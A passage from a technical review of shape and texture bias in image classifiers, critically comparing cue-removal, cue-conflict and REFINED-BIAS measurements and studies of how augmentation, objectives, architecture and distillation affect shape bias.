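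Burgert and colleagues removed one cue from ordinary photographs, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They damaged global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 classes, and 20 people took part, each seeing only one version of any image. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

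| | Global shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the texture filter. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. They add that training can reduce this dependence, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture. But the modern recipe changed the augmentation, the optimiser, the length of training and the loss, among other things, so the comparison can't show which changes mattered.

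They also trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs lost most from shuffling. Medical networks generally depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost the most from the texture filter, presumably because classes such as farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above. Some training settings differed between these groups, but all the networks minimised a form of cross-entropy. The features the networks relied on varied with what distinguished the classes, as one would expect if the data matter a great deal.

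### Unequal amounts of damage

Burgert and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the two filters removed different amounts of texture and shape, which would make the comparison between 80% and 28% unfair. They measured texture in 800 ImageNet photographs by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well edges survived. A score of 1 means no change from the original.

| Treatment | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
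|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Box blur | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| 6 × 6 shuffle | 1.000 | 0.176 |

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture measure, while the shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape measure, so a network could depend equally on both cues and still lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Box blur removes texture about as thoroughly as the shuffle removes shape, but it also destroys almost two thirds of the shape measure. The researchers chose the bilateral filter because it spares edges, which is sensible for isolating texture but makes the test mild. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce each cue. Even if both cues were reduced by the same percentage, the comparison would be inconclusive, because the two measures have no common unit.

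The filter may also fail to remove the textures that matter most. A zebra's stripes have strong edges, so a filter that preserves strong edges should leave them largely intact while removing the fine grain of the coat.

Shuffling also creates a problem by adding straight lines where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing similar lines on unshuffled images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, while real shuffling reduced it to 0.07, so the lines could account for about half of the loss. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, still scored 0.91 with the lines alone. Part of modern networks' advantage may therefore come from tolerating artificial edges better, perhaps because their training images often included pasted or erased rectangles.

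The choice of photographs probably also made the loss from reduced texture look smaller. Most of the test images were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and such images may contain plenty of other cues for the network to use. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter, a loss of 38%, compared with 20% in the main experiment. It kept 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle, and local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes.

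Compared with people, the standard ResNet-50 does depend heavily on texture. With the same filter, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the network lost 20%. This comparison avoids the problem of unequal damage because both saw identical images. But the network also lost more accuracy than people did from every other change, so the comparison doesn't show that it has a special weakness for texture.

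### Where local shape ends and texture begins

Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. The region can contain small shapes, so a wall of bottles is a texture even though a single bottle is an object. Burgert and colleagues count repeated patterns and fine surface detail as texture, and the contours of parts as local shape. They would therefore classify a dog's eye as local shape. But a dog's eye also fits inside a 33-pixel square, so a BagNet can use it, and Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNets as evidence that texture is enough for ImageNet.

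The 6 × 6 shuffle can't distinguish between the two interpretations. It cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of the positions a 33-pixel square can occupy in the image lie entirely inside one piece, so the cuts would damage nearly all the features a BagNet-33 uses, even though a BagNet ignores how features are arranged. A network that relied only on small patches might fail this test as badly as one that relied on the contours of parts.

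Farahat and colleagues shuffled features instead of pixels because cutting up an image damages the parts as well as their arrangement. Running BagNets through Burgert and colleagues' test would show how much of the 28% figure reflects broken parts. Until someone does, the safest description is that standard ImageNet networks depend strongly on detail at the scale of a few dozen pixels. Some of this detail is texture by one definition and local shape by the other.

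### Showing contours and textures separately

Kim and colleagues tried to solve these problems with a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. To make a shape picture, they isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearrange them so that no outline remains. The benchmark uses ten classes that people recognise by form, such as hourglass and clock, for the shape pictures, and ten that people recognise by surface, such as honeycomb and strawberry, for the texture pictures. Each class has 300 source images, for a total of 6,000.

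The score uses the network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label for picture $i$ has rank $r_i$, the sensitivity to a cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

over the $N$ pictures of that cue. Suppose a network ranks "hourglass" first for one contour picture, second for another and hundredth for a third. Its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or 0.50, whereas ordinary accuracy would give 0.33. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture. Kim and colleagues also compute a preference, which is one score divided by the sum of both.

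In a study with 66 people, participants correctly named 99% of the contours and 87% of the textures in the new pictures. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between people (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.98 for contours and 0.80 for textures. Another 22 people saw the original cue-conflict pictures and tried to name both classes in each. They correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.29.

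The 42% affects how to interpret the original human result. If people often can't tell that a surface belongs to an oven or a knife, some of their 95.9% shape bias may come from failing to recognise the texture rather than from preferring shape.

Networks trained on ImageNet also did better on the new pictures. Choosing from all the ImageNet labels, convolutional networks correctly classified an average of 46% of the contours and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict set. Restricting the answers to the 16 classes raised the cue-conflict figures to 20% and 30%. Kim and colleagues object to this restriction because it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network's top guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes the network appear to have recognized a cat.

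The table compares the original shape bias, as Kim and colleagues measured it with 16 classes, with the two new scores.

| Network | Shape bias, cue conflict (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet-33 | 6.2 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 26.4 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

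BagNets recognise textures well and contours badly, as expected. ResNet-50 recognises both about equally well, which is strong evidence that it doesn't work like a BagNet. AlexNet has more than twice the shape bias of VGG-16 on the cue-conflict pictures, yet it is worse at recognising both contours and textures, so the ratio is again misleading.

AlexNet's shape bias is uncertain, because Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% on the same pictures. The two groups probably tested copies from different training runs. If so, the score varies a good deal even within one architecture.

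Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for relying on ratios. The criticism of ratios is only partly fair. Burgert and colleagues do divide each accuracy by the same network's accuracy on intact images, but they report the loss for each cue separately, so a network that is bad at recognising both shape and texture can't be mistaken for one that relies more on shape.

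The new benchmark has its own weaknesses. Kim and colleagues judged it by whether its results for 32 differently trained ResNet-50s moved in the direction they expected. For example, they expected training on stylised images to raise the preference for shape, and it did. But this check shows only that the benchmark matched its makers' expectations, and a correct but surprising result would have counted against it. The results also depend on the choice of classes. On classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the methods that should favour shape had a statistically significant effect.

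The balance between the two scores also depends on how hard each set of pictures is to recognise. ResNet-50's near-equal scores mean it recognises these contours about as well as these textures. With fainter contours or sharper textures, the same network would appear biased toward texture.

### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict test measures *preference*, meaning which cue a model follows when two disagree. REFINED-BIAS doesn't measure this, because none of its pictures contain conflicting cues. The tests by Burgert and colleagues instead measure *reliance*, meaning how much accuracy depends on a cue in ordinary images, and a model's reliance can differ completely from its preference.

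The toy classifier from the first section shows how. It gives weight 1 to an outline number and weight 3 to a surface number. An ordinary picture of class A has the values (1, 3), so its score is 1 + 9 = 10 and the answer is A. The score is 1 without the surface and 9 without the outline, so the answer is A in both cases. By the removal test, this classifier relies on neither cue. If the picture has the surface of class B instead, its values are (1, −3), its score is 1 − 9 = −8, and the answer is B. The classifier's shape bias is therefore zero, although it loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

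A ResNet-50 can therefore keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced and still have a shape bias of 22%. Burgert and colleagues' results count against the claim that ImageNet networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. They don't refute the narrower finding that these networks usually name the texture class when a picture combines the shape of one class with a strong, widespread texture from another. That finding has been replicated, but the masking results show that it depends on how much of the picture the texture covers.

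Conflicts between shape and texture also reduce accuracy when the texture is confined to the object. *3DB* (2021) describes a tool that renders three-dimensional models in different poses. Its developers used it to put seven animal skins on eight objects. For images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface, changing the surface cut accuracy by 90–95%. The background can't explain this drop, but the drop alone doesn't show that the network named the animal, because an object with zebra skin is also unlike anything in its training set.

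*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) makes a stronger claim about unaltered photographs. It reports that accuracy was up to 66% higher on images containing the texture a network most associates with the correct class than on images with other textures. It also reports that more than 90% of the images in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks misclassify, contain a texture that doesn't fit the true class.

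Their method partly builds in this result. It labels a photograph's texture by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its typical outputs for pure textures. A photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb will therefore tend to get a honeycomb-like texture label, whatever it shows. People choosing from four options agreed with these labels 61% of the time, so the labels reflect the images to some extent. But when an error matches the texture label, the method can't cleanly establish whether texture caused the error or the label followed from it.

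The network trained on stylised images and then on ordinary ones shows that a classifier can become better at recognising shapes without preferring them to texture. Its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS was 0.68, well above the 0.56 of an ordinary ResNet-50, so it had kept much of what it had learned about contours. Yet its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures had fallen back to 23%.

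## Loss, data and architecture compared in one study

Hermann and colleagues varied the images, the objective and the architecture to find out which part of ordinary ImageNet training makes networks favour texture. They tested the resulting networks on the 1,200 cue-conflict pictures and reported shape bias, *shape match* and *texture match*. The last two are the percentages of all the pictures that a network classifies by shape and by texture.

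### Learning shape labels and texture labels

Texture might be easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by either shape or texture, using images with a separate label for each. If texture is easier, the networks should need fewer images or less training to learn it.

They did this with three sets of images. The first was the cue-conflict pictures. The second was ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, fog or blur, where the object counts as the shape and the type of damage as the texture. The third was a set of Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. For example, a large H made of small Es has the shape H and the texture E.

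The Navon figures give the fairest comparison. Both labels come from the same 26 letters, so the two tasks differ only in scale, and the best achievable error rate is known to be the same for both. In the cue-conflict pictures, one label may be harder to recover than the other. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the original human data and found that people told to answer by texture were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

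On the Navon figures, both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to do so. The test figures for the large-letter task used three small letters that never appeared in training, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorising combinations of large and small letters. A BagNet-17, which sees only 17-pixel squares, learned the small letters better than the large ones, so the large-letter task does seem to require combining distant parts of the image.

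Hermann and colleagues conclude that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the inductive biases of convolutional networks. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that these networks have no general difficulty learning shape. In each run, only shape or only texture predicted the label, so the experiment did not test which cue the networks rely on when both predict it, as they do in ImageNet.

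### Cropping, colour and blur

Standard ImageNet training cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and resizes it. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this makes shape a less reliable cue, because a crop often contains only part of an object's outline. They compared random crops with crops from the centre of the image.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops (%) | Shape bias, centre crops (%) | ImageNet accuracy, random crops (%) | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops (%) |
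|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Centre crops raised the shape bias of all four networks but also made them less accurate, so the higher shape bias might just reflect poorer training. This is unlikely for Inception-ResNet v2, at least, because the version trained on centre crops had a higher shape match at every stage of training.

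The study includes three ResNet-50s trained on centre crops with slightly different settings, and their shape biases were 25.2%, 25.9% and 28.4%. A gap of two or three points between two networks is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful difference.

Hermann and colleagues also changed how the images looked while keeping the random crops. Adding random noise to half of the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Distorting the colours raised it to 25.8%, and blurring raised it to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns or erasing a patch had little effect. When the researchers combined the changes that worked, the effects added up. Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

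| Change to training | Shape bias (%) | Shape match (%) | Texture match (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random crops) | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Each augmentation applied with 75% probability, not 50% | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
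| 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

All seven networks have the same architecture and learned the same labels with cross-entropy, yet the first has a strong texture bias and the last has a shape bias. Shape match more than tripled, so the ratio did not rise just because the networks stopped recognising textures. But the last step changed only the length of training and added seven points, so the data don't account for the whole increase.

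Together, colour distortion, blur and noise lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point and raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes from 22.4% to 29.8%. The later changes raised sketch accuracy only to 30.5%, but increased shape bias by another 26 points. They affected whether the networks follow shape or texture when the two conflict much more than how well the networks recognise drawings.

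### Training without labels

ImageNet's labels may themselves encourage a network to use texture. The dataset has many dog breeds, some with similar shapes, and a network that has to name the breed may need to look at the fur. An objective that doesn't use the labels would remove this pressure. Hermann and colleagues compared supervised training with four such objectives:

- **Rotation:** the network predicts whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
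- **Exemplar:** the network learns to give augmented copies of one image more similar representations than copies of different images.
- **BigBiGAN:** one network generates images from random codes and another, the encoder, turns real images into codes, while a third tries to tell the two kinds of image–code pair apart. The researchers tested the encoder.
- **SimCLR:** the network has to pick out two augmented views of the same image from a large batch of views.

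None of these objectives trains a network to name ImageNet classes, so Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained a classifier on top of them with ImageNet labels and cross-entropy. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Texture match (%) | Shape match (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.8 | 48.2 | 13.5 | 21.9 |
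| Rotation | 44.4 | 29.8 | 14.2 | 32.3 |
| Exemplar | 41.8 | 44.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| BigBiGAN | 55.4 | 37.7 | 17.7 | 31.9 |
| SimCLR | 69.2 | 29.4 | 17.3 | 37.0 |
| Supervised with SimCLR's augmentation | 76.3 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 40.4 |

SimCLR's shape bias is 15 points above that of ordinary supervised training, but this advantage appears to come from how it alters the images rather than from training without labels. SimCLR uses colour distortion and blur, both of which raise shape bias in supervised networks. A supervised network trained with the same augmentation and schedule as SimCLR has a slightly higher shape bias than SimCLR does.

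The comparison between the two supervised networks is less controlled. Their shape biases differ by 18.5 points, but they came from different collections of trained models, and SimCLR's training schedule is unusually long (1,000 epochs). Tripling the length of training added seven points in the augmentation experiment, so longer training may explain some of the 18.5-point difference.

Rotation training raised shape bias mainly by making texture answers rarer. Texture match fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape match barely moved, from 13.5% to 14.2%. If shape match had not changed, shape bias would still have risen to 31.2%. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same in every orientation doesn't help a network work out how far an image has been rotated. This would explain why the network learned less about texture, but there is little sign that it learned more about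 shape. In AlexNet, however, shape match rose from 17.5% to 21.6%, and rotation training raised shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0%.

The classifiers trained on top of the networks might also have influenced these results. To check, Hermann and colleagues left them out and found each cue-conflict picture's five nearest neighbours in the network's activity. For the supervised ResNet-50, the neighbours matched the picture's shape alone 4.3% of the time and its texture alone 60.5% of the time. For the rotation network, the figures were 3.3% and 42.7%. Shape accounts for about 7% of these matches in both networks, so rotation's advantage in ResNet-50 disappears. BigBiGAN's share was about 31%, almost the same as in the main test. They did not report this check for SimCLR.

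Other comparisons also show no consistent effect of removing the labels. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested eight self-supervised ResNet-50s, all trained with contrastive methods like SimCLR. Most had a strong texture bias. For the three SimCLR networks, which differed in width, 58.3% to 61.2% of shape-or-texture answers matched the texture, about the same as for the supervised Inception-V3 (60.7%). The study did not establish whether SimCLR's lower texture bias came from its objective or its augmentation.

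Studies differ on whether self-supervised or supervised networks have more texture bias. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021), two self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2 and BYOL, had less texture bias than a supervised network, but a third, SwAV, did not. By contrast, in *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets* (2023), convolutional networks trained on Tiny ImageNet had a higher shape preference, measured from nearest neighbours, when they were trained with labels. That paper also argues that shape bias does not come solely from the training data.

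The result also depended on the test when Kim and colleagues compared three contrastively trained ResNet-50s with a supervised baseline. Cue-conflict pictures showed no significant difference ($p=0.684$), but the team's own benchmark of separate contours and textures showed a shift towards shape ($p=0.009$). The comparison included only three contrastive networks, and the augmentations included blur, so it doesn't establish an effect of the objective either.

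### Augmentation in a contrastive objective

Counting augmentation as data works well for supervised training, because cross-entropy on labels is still a meaningful task without it. SimCLR has no task without augmentation. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the network's representations of two views of the same image, the loss for view $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

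where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. This is cross-entropy again, with the other view of the same image as the correct answer. In a batch of 4,096 images with two views each, the network has to find that view among 8,191 candidates. Without augmentation the two views would be identical, and the network could match them using any detail at all.

The augmentation therefore determines which features help to lower the loss. If it changes the colours of the two views independently, colour becomes less useful for matching them. Random crops may favour texture, because two crops of an elephant can both contain skin while showing different parts of the outline. This fits the low shape bias of the exemplar network, which also learned to match augmented copies, using random crops and conversion to greyscale. But exemplar training differs from SimCLR in other ways, including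 the form of the loss.

One could reasonably count augmentation as part of a contrastive objective, and SimCLR's objective would then explain why its shape bias is higher than that of ordinary supervised training. But augmentation, the part responsible, can be added to supervised training, as it was for the supervised network with SimCLR's augmentation. Researchers can also vary the augmentation while keeping a self-supervised loss fixed. In the 2021 study of background augmentations, adding them raised shape bias for all three self-supervised methods.

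An objective can also strengthen the effect of a given augmentation. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) adds a *consistency loss* to supervised training, which penalises a network for assigning different label probabilities to differently augmented versions of an image. With the same kinds of augmentation, adding this loss greatly raised the shape bias of a small vision transformer and tended to raise that of a ResNet-50. Cross-entropy already rewards the correct label for every version, but the consistency loss also pushes the network to give the versions similar probabilities when it is wrong or unsure. Its effect still depends on the augmentations, because it works by training the network to ignore what they change.

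### Architecture and the shape information inside networks

All the architectures that Hermann and colleagues tried preferred texture. Three CORnet models, designed to resemble the primate visual system, had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, much like those of ordinary networks. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

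Across 16 architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, but in the augmentation experiments a higher shape bias mostly came with lower accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) also finds that accuracy falls steadily as shape bias rises among ImageNet models trained in different ways. On the cue-conflict pictures, Kim and colleagues find that accuracy rises with shape bias when the architecture varies and falls when the training method varies. On their own benchmark, a stronger preference for shape goes with higher accuracy in both cases. The apparent drop in accuracy with higher shape bias may therefore depend partly on how one measures shape bias.

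Networks that classify pictures by texture still carry information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet, then trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict pictures from the networks' activity. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time. Using the same layer of ResNet-50, they identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time, although this ResNet-50 itself named the shape of only 15.7% of the pictures.

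Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's final pooling step. Much of the preference for texture therefore seems to arise near the output, where the network turns features into labels. Training with cross-entropy favors whatever combination of features predicts ImageNet's labels, and the network can represent a feature without giving it much weight in that combination.

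Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the pooling layers of a ResNeXt-50, which take the maximum activity in each small neighbourhood. They spread out the positions that each pooling step compares, so that it covers a wider area. They kept the convolutional weights fixed and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 58.7% on photographs of dog breeds and from 46.6% to 42.9% on textures. It rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs and from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes, but fell slightly on sketches.

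Sawada and colleagues describe this as a clear shift towards shape bias, but they didn't run a cue-conflict test. The gains are small, and a network that had become better at using shape should also have improved on sketches. The filters after the changed pooling layer also received activity in a layout they had not been trained on. This could make it harder for the network to distinguish similar classes, such as dog breeds, without making it rely more on shape.

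Hermann and colleagues conclude that architecture and objective both affect texture bias, but that the statistics of the training data matter most. Geirhos and colleagues cite the work for this conclusion in their 2020 study. The evidence mostly supports it for the changes that Hermann and colleagues tried. When they changed the objective, an AlexNet trained on rotation had a shape bias of 51.1% with a linear classifier on top. Augmentation raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 55.2%, and to 62.2% with longer training. However, the ranking depends on how far they varied each factor. They combined several augmentations that each raised shape bias, but never combined the most favourable objective with the most favourable architecture and augmentation.

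### Weight decay, learning rate and sparsity

The networks in these comparisons generally used weight decay. In an appendix, Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of this added regulariser by training ResNet-50s with different combinations of weight decay strength and learning rate. They used the 16 classes of the cue-conflict test, with 1,000 photographs per class. Shape bias was higher when both settings were higher, and networks trained with lower learning rates gave more texture answers. The shape biases ranged from roughly 15% to 30%.

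The grid included runs with no weight decay, and these networks were also biased towards texture. Texture bias therefore doesn't depend on weight decay, and stronger weight decay seems to reduce it, if anything. The runs without weight decay still used random crops and batch normalisation, which might also count as regularisation.

The learning rate itself affected shape bias. Accuracy depended mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay, and relatively little on the learning rate alone, so networks of similar accuracy could differ in shape bias because the optimiser took steps of different sizes. Hermann and colleagues suggest that large steps make training noisier, which might act like adding noise to the images, but they didn't test this explanation.

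Limiting the number of active positions in a layer has a larger effect. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used an operation called Top-K, which keeps the strongest responses in each channel (one filter applied across the whole image) and sets the others to zero. With 10% or 20% of responses kept, already trained AlexNet and VGG16 networks reached shape biases at least as high as those of the best vision transformers in the comparison.

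These networks had the same weights as before, so neither the objective nor the training data can explain the change. One possible reason is that the texture in these pictures also fills the background, so Top-K may remove many weak responses that together favour the texture class. Li and colleagues found some evidence that strong and weak responses differ. When they generated images to match a network's activity without its strongest responses, much of the structure disappeared and mostly texture remained.

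Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s with Top-K in place, on two sets of ten ImageNet classes with distinctive shapes. Accuracy on stylised versions of the test images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other, and accuracy on ordinary images rose by about two points. The networks recognised objects better when the original texture was gone, but this test doesn't measure shape bias, because the new texture didn't belong to a competing class. A sparsity constraint can help a network use shape, at least with ten classes, but the experiment doesn't show how it would affect full ImageNet training.

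### Learning from an event camera's predictions

Changing the target of training can also raise shape bias without changing the photographs that a network sees. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate the label probabilities of a trained teacher. Their teacher had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and therefore picks up edges more reliably than surfaces. The student, a ResNet-34, saw ordinary ImageNet photographs and minimised

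$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha T^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy on the correct labels and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The constant $T=3$ makes both sets of probabilities less extreme. Most students used $\alpha=0.2$. The table shows how the results depended on what the teacher was trained on.

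| Teacher's images | Student's shape bias (%) | Student's ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 21.2 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4 | 74.7 |
| Greyscale photographs | 25.1 | 74.6 |
| Edge maps | 27.0 | 71.2 |
| Black-and-white images | 28.4 | 64.8 |
| Event camera | 37.5 | 69.7 |
| Event camera, no correct labels ($\alpha=1$) | 48.7 | 53.5 |

Adding a teacher changes the student's objective, but a teacher trained on ordinary photographs left shape bias almost unchanged. The increase in shape bias depended on what the teacher predicted, which it had learned from images in another data set. The experiment is therefore hard to classify as a change of objective or of data.

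The event-camera teacher also classified only 48.4% of its own test images correctly, so its vague predictions might have had some effect regardless of their content. Inaccuracy alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the teacher trained on edge maps was nearly as inaccurate, at 55.8%, and its student had a shape bias of only 27.0%. But the two students recognised sketches about equally well, with 27.9% accuracy for the edge-map student and 28.1% for the event-camera student. As in the augmentation experiments, the preference for shape in conflicting pictures changed without a matching change in how well the network recognised drawings.

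Some training settings also differed between the students. The students with photographic, greyscale and black-and-white teachers used a lower learning rate than the event-camera student, and Hermann and colleagues found lower shape bias at lower learning rates. The student that learned without correct labels saw only centre crops, while the others also saw random crops, so part of its 48.7% may be due to the cropping.

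## Networks trained when several features predict the label equally well

In the Navon experiment by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, only the large letter or only the small one predicted the label, so the experiment did not test which cue networks use when both predict it. ImageNet photographs contain both shape and texture, but nobody knows exactly how well each predicts the labels. Artificial images can be designed so that two features both predict every training label perfectly. A network can then reach the same cross-entropy with either feature, so a consistent preference for one must come from something other than the loss.

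### What an untrained network already carries

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built an image set called Trifeature for this purpose. Each image shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. The textures are fine enough to tell apart within a square of 10 × 10 pixels. The set contains 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in total, and the researchers could control how strongly any two features were correlated by choosing which images to use. They also used Navon figures, rotating the large and small letters independently.

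Before training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images, they tested which features a linear classifier could decode from the networks' activity with random weights. In both architectures, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which is plausible because even random weights give different sums for red and blue pixels. On the Navon figures, a classifier using the same layer of untrained AlexNet identified the large and small letters with more than 60% accuracy each, compared with 4.3% for guessing. With untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

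Next, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one feature while the other two varied independently of the label. The target feature became easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. Training on colour, for example, removes some of the shape information present in the untrained network.

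### Two cues for one label

The researchers then made two features perfectly redundant, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. After training, one feature was much easier to decode than the other in both architectures. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which was also the order before training. In AlexNet, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode from some layers than before training, although it predicted every label.

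They also tried weaker correlations, in which the target feature always predicted the label and a second feature matched the target only some of the time. At most levels of correlation, training made the second feature harder to decode by about the same amount. It became slightly easier to decode than before training only when it matched the target 90% of the time.

These preferences may not be purely an implicit bias, because the networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0001. Cross-entropy alone does not favour either of two perfect cues, but adding a penalty on the weights may favour the cue that needs smaller weights. A network can also represent a feature clearly without relying on it much. For example, an ImageNet-trained AlexNet carries clear information about shape but still classifies mostly by texture. The Trifeature results therefore show which feature the networks represent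 more clearly, but not how they would classify a red trapezoid.

### An easy cue that is less reliable

To measure directly how much a network uses each feature, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on lists of 32 zeros and ones, using cross-entropy and gradient descent. Half of each list held an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can detect. The other half held a hard feature based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the result by itself, so a network needs at least one hidden layer to compute it. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They then tested the network on lists in which one of the two features no longer carried any information.

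When the easy feature was nearly useless, the network relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still more reliable, and this made the network less accurate. A network that used the hard feature could have fitted the labels better and so reached a lower loss.

Researchers call this tendency towards simple functions *simplicity bias*. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case that Shah and co-workers found in 2020. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half alone predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answer. Larger networks, regularisation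 and ensembles did not help.

Hermann and Lampinen's result may be partly due to their small training set of 256 lists. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a complicated rule takes longer to describe but slightly shortens the description of every example it predicts better. These reductions add up with more data, so learners should move from simple cues to complex ones, as networks did on their partly synthetic benchmark. By the same reasoning, more data should not help a complex cue that is exactly as predictive as a simple one, because using it does not make the examples' descriptions any shorter.

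### Availability and predictivity

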